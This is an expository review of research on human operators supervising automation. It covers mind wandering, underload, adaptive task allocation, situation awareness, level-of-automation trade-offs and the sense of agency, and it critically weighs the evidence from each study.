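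People may not notice their thoughts drifting, or may not want to admit it, so Gouraud did not rely on self-reports alone and also measured participants' eyes and brain activity. Mind wandering came with changes in pupil size and blinking. It also came with changes in two signals from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. These were the N1, an early response to something seen or heard, and the alpha rhythm. People seem to have taken in less of what was in front of them when they reported thinking about something unrelated to the task.

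Underload explains these findings more easily than overload does. Steering by hand is more demanding than watching, yet people kept their minds on the task better while steering. But the experiments tracked where people's thoughts went, not how many rare signals they missed, so they don't settle the dispute about the clock test.

A survey of pilots in the same thesis found that those more prone to unrelated thoughts also reported more problems with their autopilots. This is only a correlation between self-reports. Gouraud doubted that designers should try to eliminate mind wandering, since it may benefit operators. He suggested designing systems that work despite it and give people the information they need when they have to take over.

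### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Laboratory studies of attention are usually much shorter than a working shift, but two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to that length. Jobs such as flying Predator drones motivated the experiments. One pilot quoted by Mkrtchyan and colleagues described that work as 90% "sheer boredom".

The earlier study, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), had 30 people each supervise a team of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched an area for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automatic planner organized most of this, while the operator identified targets, approved weapon launches, answered messages and reviewed new plans. Participants sat three to a room, with a second screen for their own use, and the best performer could win a $250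 gift card.

The mission required participants to work for only 1.87% of the four hours, or about four and a half minutes, but they worked for 11.4%, or about 27 minutes. They created extra searches, asked for new plans and edited targets, though nothing required them to. Prompts to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes were meant to vary the workload, but total working time was much the same in all three groups, as we would expect if people find having too little to do unpleasant and add work to make up for it.

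They did not fill the rest of the time with watching. Hart classified their behavior from video:

| State | Share of the four hours | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directed attention | 34% | Watching or using the interface and doing nothing else |
| Divided attention | 22% | Eating, stretching or glancing at others while facing the screen |
| Distracted | 44% | Reading, checking email, sleeping, talking with their backs to the screen |

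Directed attention declined over the first three hours and then leveled off. The figures may overstate participants' attention, because someone who is facing the screen but thinking about something else can look the same on video as someone who is watching it.

Performance suffered less than you might expect from these figures. Some people did better than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and some did worse. People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets more effectively, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and only marginally significant. The best performer directed her attention to the screen 75% of the time, but three of the top eight were below the average of 34%, and one was at only 17%.

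This isn't too reassuring, because the comparison with a moderate workload was between separate studies. More importantly, the scores measured how well the people and the planner carried out the mission, not whether anyone would notice the planner going wrong. Someone who reads a book and looks up every so often can do well at a slow mission with a few targets, but may do much worse at catching the kind of silent failure that Bainbridge worried about.

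The extra work people gave themselves had mixed effects. Operators who did more were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with tracking, which went best when they left the planner alone. Each additional percentage point of time spent working was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in the share of time that the vehicles kept track of their targets. The busier operators also answered questions about the mission less accurately. Keeping operators busy may keep them awake, but they may also disrupt what the machine was doing well.

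In the second MIT experiment, by Mkrtchyan and colleagues, nine participants each did two four-hour sessions of a similar mission. They directed their attention to the task 64% of the time and were distracted only 12% of the time. The mission required work 2.1% of the time, almost as little as Hart's, so the difference in attention between the two experiments probably comes mostly from the people. Most of Mkrtchyan's participants scored low on a boredom-proneness questionnaire, although their scores did not predict their performance. An average from either experiment is therefore a poor guide to how attentive a particular operator will be.

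### Getting attention back

*Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review mainly of supervisory control, concluded that choosing suitable people and designing better tasks could reduce boredom, but that other remedies needed more development and testing. Researchers have tried at least three ways to restore attention during a watch, with mixed results.

The most successful remedy was to give the task back to people for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in another multitask flight simulation, in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine. During the first 40 minutes with automation, all groups were poor at detecting its failures. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen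 below a set standard. When the automation came back on, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than the group that had never taken over.

It isn't clear why this worked. Ten minutes of doing the task may have reminded people what a fault looks like, led them to reconsider a settled view of the automation, or just relieved the monotony. A comparison group that got some other kind of break would have helped separate these explanations.

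Handing back the task gives the operator one more job to do. If the machine does that job better than she does, performance on it will drop for those ten minutes. The drop does little harm in a simulator, but might do more in a chemical plant. It is also hard to hand control only to the people who need it, because someone first has to measure how well they are monitoring, and a system that fails once a year provides too few failures to measure this.

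Switching between manual and automated control need not do much harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 people went through the same cycle four times: ten minutes of manual control, ten with one of three tasks automated, and ten more of manual control. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people went back to manual control. But each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss, and ten minutes of automation is very little time to lose touch with a task.

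A more ambitious idea is to let the operator's own state decide when the switch happens. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used an index of engagement calculated from the EEG:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the shares of the signal's power in three frequency bands. The index is 10 when beta is 25% and the other two add up to 50%, and it drops to 5 when beta falls to 15% and the others rise to 60%. The computer calculated the index over a 20-second window, updated it every two seconds, and used it to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual control. Such systems are meant to keep the operator moderately engaged, so their design is based on the assumption that too little arousal is at least part of the problem.

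Earlier studies had found that a system of this type improved people's tracking. Bailey and colleagues tested whether it would also help people monitor a separate automated system. Half of their 40 students used the real system. Each of the others got the same pattern of switches as someone in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. The design is good because any difference between the groups has to come from matching the switches to the person.

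Performance did not differ significantly on any task. Students with a high potential for complacency did have better situation awareness with the brain-based system, but that subgroup was small, with perhaps ten students using the real system. This result also depends on a questionnaire of doubtful relevance. According to Merritt and colleagues, the standard scale for complacency potential consists mostly of questions about how much people trust various machines, such as whether they feel safer using a cash machine than a bank teller. It contains little about whether people would check the machines.

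In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, students could press a button to turn on the automation for ten seconds. They managed their resources worse and reported a higher workload than partners who had the automation switched on at the same times without choosing it. Deciding when to use automation is an extra task, which a busy operator may not welcome.

The simplest remedy is a periodic alert. Mkrtchyan and colleagues got the idea from the second-best performer in Hart's experiment, who was distracted about 45% of the time but returned to the screen in a regular cycle. To prompt the same cycle, they played doorbell-like chimes through participants' headphones in one of two sessions, more often at some times than at others.

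The chimes had no significant effect on performance or attention overall, and scores seemed lower with them. Some participants found them confusing because they couldn't see why the system was alerting them when they were already paying attention. Only the most distracted of the nine participants had attention that rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above average in the session with chimes and below average in the session without them, and the researchers concluded that alerts can help distracted operators.

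That conclusion relies heavily on one participant. He scored lower with the alerts than without them, although he did the session with alerts first, when he had less practice. Even if the alerts had affected nobody, nine separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would have had about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant correlation. Alerts may well help people whose attention has drifted and annoy those who are still paying attention, but a proper test would need a larger group of people who find it hard to keep watching.

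## Why watching gives less understanding than doing

An operator who took in every reading for a whole shift could still fail to understand what was happening, because watching a system tests her ideas about how it works much less than acting on it does.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Suppose an operator has to keep the water in a tank at a steady level. Other equipment draws off 10 liters a minute, so she sets the inlet valve to let in 10. Then a pipe starts leaking 2 liters a minute. Based on her mental model, she expects the level to hold steady, so when it drops, she knows something has changed. She opens the valve to 12, the level stops dropping, and she now knows how big the leak is.

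If an automatic controller runs the valve, it raises the inflow to 12 soon after the leak starts, and the level hardly moves. Someone watching the level sees what she expected. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault like this until it is too big to control.

A watcher can detect the leak from the valve reading only if she remembers that it is usually 10 and works out what the extra 2 liters mean. She could test her model by guessing what the controller will do next and then checking, but if she skips the guess, she won't discover that her model is wrong. The person at the valve can't easily skip guessing, because she needs some idea of what will happen before she can decide how far to turn the valve.

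### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels, which would look like this for the leaking tank:

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Noticing the relevant facts | The valve is letting in 12 liters a minute |
| 2. Comprehension | Understanding what they mean | The tank is losing 2 liters a minute through a leak |
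| 3. Projection | Foreseeing what comes next | The valve can supply 15 liters at most, so the level will drop if the leak grows beyond 5 |

Paying attention may be enough for the first level, but the other two also require a good mental model.

Researchers often measure situation awareness with a method Endsley also proposed. They stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the operator what was going on, then compare her answers with the facts. Others infer awareness from her behavior, for example by counting a missed fault as a sign of poor awareness. This is less informative, because she may have missed the fault for some other reason.

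Poor situation awareness is a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem. In a presentation on aviation, Endsley says the problem includes trouble detecting a failure and trouble working out what state the system is in. An alarm can help with detection, but the operator still has to work out what went wrong.

In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) list declining vigilance, complacency and lost situation awareness as the usual explanations for the problem. They suggest that a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action, may also contribute.

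### Navigating with an expert system

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on why automation reduces situation awareness. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying rules based on specialist knowledge. MITRE, a US research organization, describes the five levels of control that they compared:

| Level | What the person does | What the system does |
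|---|---|---|
| No automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Makes suggestions |
| Consensual AI | Agrees to the system's decision | Decides and acts |
| Monitored AI | Can veto the system's decision | Decides and acts |
| Full automation | Nothing | Decides and acts |

Only full automation makes a person a strictly passive monitor, though someone who rarely uses her veto under monitored AI would come close.

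The expert system then failed, and participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions without it. How much control people had kept made a major difference to their awareness. Linda Onnasch and colleagues later summarized the results with a correlation that runs from −1 to +1 and is negative when more automation goes with worse results. It was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness, and zero for workload.

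The participants who had more automation knew the basic facts about as well as people working by hand did, but they understood less well what those facts meant for their goals. This is the main reason to think that someone can watch attentively and still fail to understand. If the automation had only made people stop looking, they should have known fewer of the facts.

Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes of the lower understanding, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people get. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in information without having to use it to make a decision. Fading skills are an unlikely explanation because people have little time to lose skills during a laboratory experiment.

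This is an argument by elimination, because the experiment didn't measure passive processing directly. A more direct test would have some watchers write down their own choice before seeing each of the system's decisions. If passive processing is the cause, those watchers should understand the situation better than the others and recover faster, even though the system still makes every decision.

It is also unclear how much harm the slower decisions would do. A few extra seconds can be disastrous just before a landing but matter little in a chemical process that takes hours to change. Someone who has just seen an expert system fail may have good reason to think more carefully.

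### Learning by controlling

If people learn by acting, those who have run a system by hand should be better at monitoring it. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) tested this with 18 people and a tracking task, in which a cursor follows a moving target around a screen. People either controlled or monitored the system and had to detect changes in how it responded.

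In an earlier experiment with 16 people, described in *The Internal Model*, these were sudden changes in the "order" of the control. The position of a control stick might at first set the cursor's speed and later set its acceleration:

before the change: speed = k × stick position

after the change: acceleration = k × stick position

Suppose k, the stick's sensitivity, is 1, and someone holds the stick one unit to the right, with the cursor starting from rest. Before the change, the cursor travels 1 cm in the first second and 3 cm in three seconds. After the change, it travels 0.5 cm in the first second but 4.5 cm in three seconds. The person holding the stick knows how she moved it, so she can tell that the response is wrong. A watcher sees the cursor lag and then overshoot, and has to work out whether the target, the autopilot or the system is responsible.

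In the 1982 experiment, people detected the changes faster and more accurately when they were in control. People who had learned by controlling were also better at detecting changes when they later monitored, with no stick to feel, so the advantage probably didn't come only from feeling what their hand was doing. They used different cues from people who had no manual experience, and they seem to have learned something about the system that helped them interpret what they saw.

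Practice at monitoring, however, did not help people who later took control. This supports Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never run a plant by hand. Hours of watching may make them feel experienced without preparing them to take over. But the experiment was small, and tracking a cursor is very different from running a chemical plant.

Not all research from this period found an advantage for the person in control. MITRE describes earlier findings, including some by Ephrath and Curry, in which people seemed to detect failures better under automatic control. Ephrath and Curry concluded that a person's role affected detection independently of workload. Over five years of experiments, however, Kessel and Wickens consistently found that people were generally slower to detect a failure and recover from it when they were monitoring.

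The type of failure may explain some of the disagreement. Kessel and Wickens changed how the system responded to its controls, a change that the person using those controls is well placed to notice. She would have less of an advantage with a fault that showed up only on a separate instrument, and if steering kept her busy, she might well notice it later than a watcher would.

### Air traffic controllers who only watch

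Air traffic controllers have far more experience of their task than the participants in most of these experiments. Under proposals known as Free Flight, pilots could choose their routes more freely and would take over some of the responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would mostly monitor the traffic.

In a 2001 study, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman compared active control with passive monitoring. Eighteen air traffic controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, with moderate or heavy traffic. They were worse at detecting potential conflicts between aircraft when they were only monitoring, and also when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

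Under Free Flight, pilots as well as machines take over decisions from controllers, so these results suggest that losing the active role is harmful whoever takes it over. But they don't show whether the controllers looked less often or understood less of what they saw.

Controllers in another simulation, with four half-hour scenarios, also had poorer situation awareness when they were monitoring, and it got worse as their task load increased. But they thought their awareness was the same as when they were in active control. An operator who makes this mistake will be overconfident about taking over and won't know that she needs time to catch up first.

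### Keeping the operator partly involved

If people lose understanding when they stop making decisions, automating only part of the job might help. Endsley and Kiris's results offered some support for this. A correlation of −0.84 would result if people working by hand did best, those with full automation did worst, and those at the three levels in between tied. Other patterns would also give that figure, but this one fits Endsley and Kiris's conclusion that people keep more awareness when they keep some control.

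A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), shows that it matters which part of the job a designer automates. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people tried different ways of sharing these functions with a computer, and the automation sometimes failed.

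While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. However, situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option, the opposite of what we would expect from the passive processing account. People may have had more time to study the situation because they didn't have to choose.

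Someone can have good situation awareness and still recover slowly from a failure because she hasn't been doing the job. Involving people can also worsen performance even when nothing fails. When the person and the computer generated options together, they performed worse than when either did it alone.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages. In a hospital, for example, a machine might point out abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the treatment through an infusion pump. The last two are later stages because the machine helps choose or carry out an action instead of just assessing the patient.

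Many of the original papers did not report how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. Then they calculated the correlation between the two rankings in each experiment and averaged these correlations:

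| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

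A designer who accepts this trade-off may still be right to choose more automation. If each system fails at the same rate, the comparison depends on:

expected cost per hour = routine cost per hour + failures per hour × cost of each failure

Suppose a system that only gives advice costs 10 an hour to run, plus 1,000 for each failure. A system that chooses and acts costs 6 an hour but 5,000 for each failure, because its operators recover less well. The second system is cheaper overall if failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours. But designers often don't know the failure rate of a new system, or how badly its operators will cope.

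The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens recovery and situation awareness. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found that it was worse with more automation. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Onnasch and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which only detect an effect in the expected direction. This is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, but neither harmful effect would have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

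The measure of situation awareness is also rather broad. It included errors such as following bad advice from the automation, which Onnasch and colleagues took as evidence that people had not realized the machine was wrong. But someone who follows bad advice may have understood the situation and trusted the machine more than herself.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the biggest risk arose when automation went from helping people assess a situation to choosing actions for them. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. They linked this to the "generation effect" from memory research, in which people remember things they produce themselves better than things they just read. An operator who chooses her own actions should likewise understand the situation better when the automation fails.

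This may be true, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary have a result for recovery, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and another author of the meta-analysis. The experiment with Kaber is also evidence against the idea, because recovery suffered when people stopped carrying out actions, and awareness improved when the computer chose for them.

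Better displays might reduce the harm. Lecture slides from NASA recommend transparency because it supports situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display made a difference in the 18 experiments, but they had too little data to rule it out. The number of tasks participants had to do didn't seem to matter either. This is some evidence that competing tasks, which make monitoring gauges much harder, are not the only cause of poor recovery.

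### Trained crews in a nuclear plant simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. These four experiments showed little sign of a trade-off, though one of them gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

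However, only one of the four experiments, a 2005 study of air traffic controllers, has a result for recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation on any measure. These experiments are a good reason not to assume that the trade-off applies to professionals, but they are far too few to show that it doesn't.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published a test of their own, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Their situation awareness increased with automation. Neither their workload nor their performance when something failed changed in the way predicted.

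In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe similar results from their other simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in to support it when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track of what was happening, had experts examine 17 probable cases, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting situation awareness or performance during failures. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

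In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the 2019 experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, their claim about what happens when the automation fails. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system helping the crews kept working. More help from a working system could easily make crews better at dealing with a faulty valve.

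They also objected that the experiment measured situation awareness by testing whether crews knew which readings were important at a given moment. A crew can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference.

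The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more weight. They are weak evidence for either side, since the controllers who failed to notice their loss of awareness show how unreliable such reports can be.

The most serious of these problems is that Jamieson and Skraaning didn't test an automation failure, so they can't claim that trained crews recover just as well when a highly automated system breaks down. They can claim that more automation need not harm crews dealing with plant faults, and that evidence of the trade-off in realistic plant simulations is lacking. Onnasch and colleagues can claim that the trade-off often appears in simpler laboratory tasks, but they can't say how large it would be in a control room.

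It may well be smaller there. Professional crews know their plant well, work as a team and practice for emergencies, whereas none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants experience automation failures during training. But a real system may work for years before it fails, so operators have much longer to lose touch with it than participants in any experiment.

Jamieson and Skraaning also make a more practical objection: the degree of automation is hard to define in real workplaces. When they tried to classify six scenarios from a 1998 simulator study by how much the automatic equipment did, they could justify almost any classification by changing how they counted. Several airlines also began with fixed levels of automation for their pilots but gave them up, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit on a single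 scale. Even if the trade-off is real, a designer may not be able to tell which of two complicated systems is more automated.

In a better test, licensed crews would use a procedure system that works reliably for a long time, then suggests a wrong step or stops working. The researchers could then ask the crews which valves are open and measure how long they take to recover, comparing crews who had been choosing the steps themselves with crews who had only been watching.

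## How automation weakens the feeling of control

Operators who choose each step usually have a strong sense of agency, the feeling that they cause and control what happens. Automation often weakens this feeling, which could contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem if people watch less carefully when they no longer feel they are causing what happens. There is fairly good evidence that automation changes the sense of agency, but much less evidence that this change worsens operators' performance.

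Feeling in control is different from being in control. Someone can press a button that isn't connected to anything and feel that she caused whatever happened next. A pilot can feel that she has little control even while the autopilot carries out exactly the commands she gave it.

### Two ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people to rate it, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that when people notice that an experiment has several conditions, they tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

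The usual alternative is intentional binding. When people cause something on purpose, the interval between the action and its effect tends to feel shorter than it was. In the original procedure, a person watches a clock hand that goes around every 2.56 seconds and uses it to report when she pressed a key or heard a tone. In some blocks, she presses a key that does nothing, or hears a tone she didn't cause. In others, her keypress produces a tone a quarter of a second later.

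Suppose a participant places the keypress 15 milliseconds later when it produces a tone than when it does nothing, and places the tone 45 milliseconds earlier when she caused it than when she did not. The perceived times of the two events have moved towards each other by 15 + 45 = 60 milliseconds, which is the size of the binding. Many later experiments leave out the clock and ask people to estimate the interval between the keypress and the tone.

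Binding is harder to fake than a rating, but it is less clear what it measures. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, found binding even when a computer produced the tone through a button that went down by itself. They interpret this as a "vicarious" sense of agency, a feeling of authorship for what another agent does. But people may simply perceive two events as closer together when they think one caused the other. If so, weaker binding does not necessarily mean that people feel less in control.

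### Comparing predictions with results

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017) describe in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*. When someone decides to move, her brain prepares a command for her muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what she will see and feel. It then compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, she feels that she caused the result, and if they don't, she is more likely to attribute it to something else. The same process may explain why people can't tickle themselves, since their brains already predict the touch.

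Automation can interfere with this in two ways. If the autopilot turns the aircraft, the pilot hasn't sent a command to her muscles, so she has no prediction of this kind to compare with the turn. If she steers and the machine adjusts her steering, she has a prediction, but the aircraft may not do quite what she predicted.

The model works less well for events outside the body. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard instructions describing another person's movements in advance and felt some control over those movements, although they had sent no commands. People can also feel strongly in control when they reach their goal by a movement they didn't predict. So an operator's sense of agency probably depends both on whether her hand was involved and on whether the machine does what she intended.

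### Avoiding other aircraft with an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested what happens when a machine takes over more and more of a task. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace lab but had no particular expertise in flying. They watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way, and then someone or something had to change the heading. The computer always pointed out the conflict, and the rest of the work varied:

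| Level of automation | What the participant did | What the computer also did |
|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Chose a heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it | Nothing |
| Automatic decision | Set the heading and pressed the button | Chose the heading |
| Automatic decision and setting | Pressed the button | Chose and set the heading |
| Full automation | Watched | Chose, set and engaged the heading |

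A message then showed whether the maneuver had resolved the conflict. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the new heading took effect, and participants estimated the delay. After nine conflicts at one level of automation, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

With each step towards full automation, participants gave lower ratings and judged the delay to be longer. Berberian and colleagues interpret this as a gradual loss of agency. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

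The ratings are not surprising, because participants who had done less of the work had in fact caused less of the result. The time estimates are more interesting because participants at the first three levels pressed the same button and judged the same interval, yet it seemed longer to them when the computer had already chosen or set the heading. This suggests that the decisions leading up to an action also contribute to the feeling of having caused its effects. However, being busier beforehand might also have changed how participants judged time, regardless of how much control they felt.

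The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 across the four levels, meaning that ratings were lower where time estimates were longer. Berberian and colleagues took this as support for using binding to measure agency. But any two measures that change steadily over the same four levels will correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

### When a machine's help makes people feel more in control

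Some kinds of automation strengthen the feeling of control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Wen and others, in which people used two keys to steer a dot into a square. In one condition, the computer ignored any command that would have moved the dot away from the square. People did better and felt more in control with this help, even though the computer was overruling some of their commands. A later experiment found the same when participants knew about the help.

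Ueda and colleagues then varied the amount of help. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the center of a moving bar, while the computer secretly corrected part of their error:

visible error = (1 − level of automation) × the participant's own error

If a participant was 30 millimeters off target, she saw the cursor 20 millimeters off at about 33% automation and 3 millimeters off at 90%. At 100%, the joystick had no effect and she saw the cursor exactly on target.

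In the first experiment, people felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. At 66% their ratings of control were not significantly different from those without automation, and at 100% they were lower. Their ratings of their own performance, however, kept rising up to full automation. The second experiment tested levels from 80% upwards and found that the feeling of control began to decline above 90%.

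These results are compatible with Berberian and colleagues' findings. People with the joystick steered the whole time and saw the cursor go roughly where they wanted, whereas in the aircraft task the computer took over whole steps. Ueda and colleagues suggest that giving operators a little continuous control may be enough to preserve their sense of agency.

Automated help that people don't notice isn't obviously a good idea. At 90% automation, a participant could feel that she was tracking well while her own movements were ten times as far off target as the cursor. If the help suddenly stopped, she would see her whole error for the first time. Until then, she would have had no reason to doubt her skill, so the unnoticed help could add to human superiority bias.

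### Anticipating a partner

When two people work together, each seems to represent the other's actions much as she represents her own. Psychologists call this co-representation. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* explains that in a piano duet, for example, each player needs some idea of what the other is about to play in order to time her own part.

The usual test starts with the Simon effect. Suppose someone has to press a right-hand key for a green circle and a left-hand key for a red one. The circle's position is irrelevant, but a green circle on the left prompts her to press the left key, so she responds more slowly than when it appears on the right. If she only has to respond to green circles, the effect disappears, because there is no second response to interfere with the first.

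The effect returns if another person sits beside her and responds to the red circles. Her own task hasn't changed, but she responds more slowly when a green circle appears on her partner's side. According to the co-representation account, she represents her partner's response as if it were one of her own.

Sahaï and others tried this with a computer as the partner in a 2019 experiment, cited by Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*. The 15 participants showed the Simon effect when they worked with another person but not when they worked with the computer. Their estimates of the time between a keypress and a tone also suggested a sense of agency for the human partner's keypresses but not for the computer's.

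If this is generally true, people can anticipate a human colleague's actions without effort in a way that they can't anticipate a machine's. An operator would have to work out what the machine was about to do from its displays or her knowledge of its rules, which takes time and attention. But the experiment measured small delays in pressing a key, not how well people predicted what the computer would do. People can also anticipate a machine without representing its actions as their own, as a driver does when she knows that an amber light will turn red.

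Results with machine partners vary a good deal. *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors* reported a Simon effect with both a computer partner and a supposed human one. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration* found that the effect was smaller when a partner's actions were unpredictable, but that giving people a sense of agency over those actions did not change its size. This suggests that the sense of agency can change without affecting co-representation, and that designers may gain more by making a machine predictable than by making it seem like part of the operator. Researchers still disagree about what causes the joint Simon effect, so basing advice about control rooms on it is risky.

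Studies of binding with artificial partners are also inconsistent. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed a key to produce a tone alongside a hidden partner. They showed binding with a human partner whether or not they believed they had caused the tone, but showed none with a computer, even when they believed they had caused it. Simply sharing a task with a computer therefore seemed to weaken their sense of agency for their own actions.

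Le and colleagues found the reverse. They had 142 people stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby", a program that could also stop it. People said they felt less in control with Bobby, but their binding was stronger. A second experiment showed that these effects depended on Bobby's ability to act, not just its presence. Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how responsible people think they are, while binding reflects how strongly they connect an action with its effect. If that is right, the two measures agreed in the aircraft task partly because of the task itself.

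Findings on robots are also mixed. Roselli and colleagues review experiments in which people showed binding for the actions of a robotic hand and of iCub, a humanoid robot. People also showed binding for Cozmo, a small robot that doesn't look human, so a robot doesn't need to look human for binding to occur. But they did so only when Cozmo physically pressed a key, not when it sent a digital command. Le and colleagues describe experiments by Ciardo and others in which people felt less in control when a robot could also act than when they were alone. A mechanical pump did not have this effect.

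Some researchers describe human partners as sharing "we-agency", in which each person's sense of agency merges into a collective one. Others argue for dropping the concept. When people moved in synchrony with a partner, which should encourage merging, they felt no less personal agency. We would also expect binding for both partners' actions if each person kept their own sense of agency and had a separate one for their partner's actions. The critics have the better case for now, since their account explains the same results without assuming an extra state of mind. Designers who want operators and machines to feel like a "we" may therefore be aiming for something that does not exist even between people.

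### Does feeling less in control make people monitor badly?

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that the sense of agency helps explain why people perform badly after watching automation. In their account, an operator who loses it pays less attention, responds less to errors, becomes less involved in the task and is less willing to accept the system. Researchers have measured parts of this chain, but mostly in separate experiments:

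| Proposed link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| More automation weakens the sense of agency | Measured, though some assistance strengthens it |
| People attend less to events they don't feel they control | Measured in experiments on attention |
| The brain responds less to errors when people feel less agency | Measured from brain activity |
| People remember things less well when they feel no agency over them | Measured in experiments on memory |
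| Operators notice failures late or recover badly because they have lost the sense of agency | Proposed |

Even if automation reduces felt control and felt control affects attention, the combined effect could be weak. Suppose automation correlates with felt control at −0.5, felt control correlates with attention at 0.3, and automation affects attention only through felt control. Automation would then correlate with attention at −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15, which is too small to explain much of the neglect that researchers see in monitoring experiments.

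The causation could also run the other way. An operator who has nothing to do may stop paying attention and therefore feel less involved. Or losing her task may separately reduce both her attention and her feeling of control. Berberian and colleagues left to future research whether systems that give people a stronger sense of agency also improve performance.

A direct test would keep the operator's task the same and change only how much control she feels. Researchers could adapt Ueda and colleagues' method by giving two groups the same joystick and the same automation, but leading one group to believe that its movements mattered more. The automation would then fail without warning. If the group that felt more in control noticed the failure sooner and recovered better, its stronger sense of agency would explain the difference.

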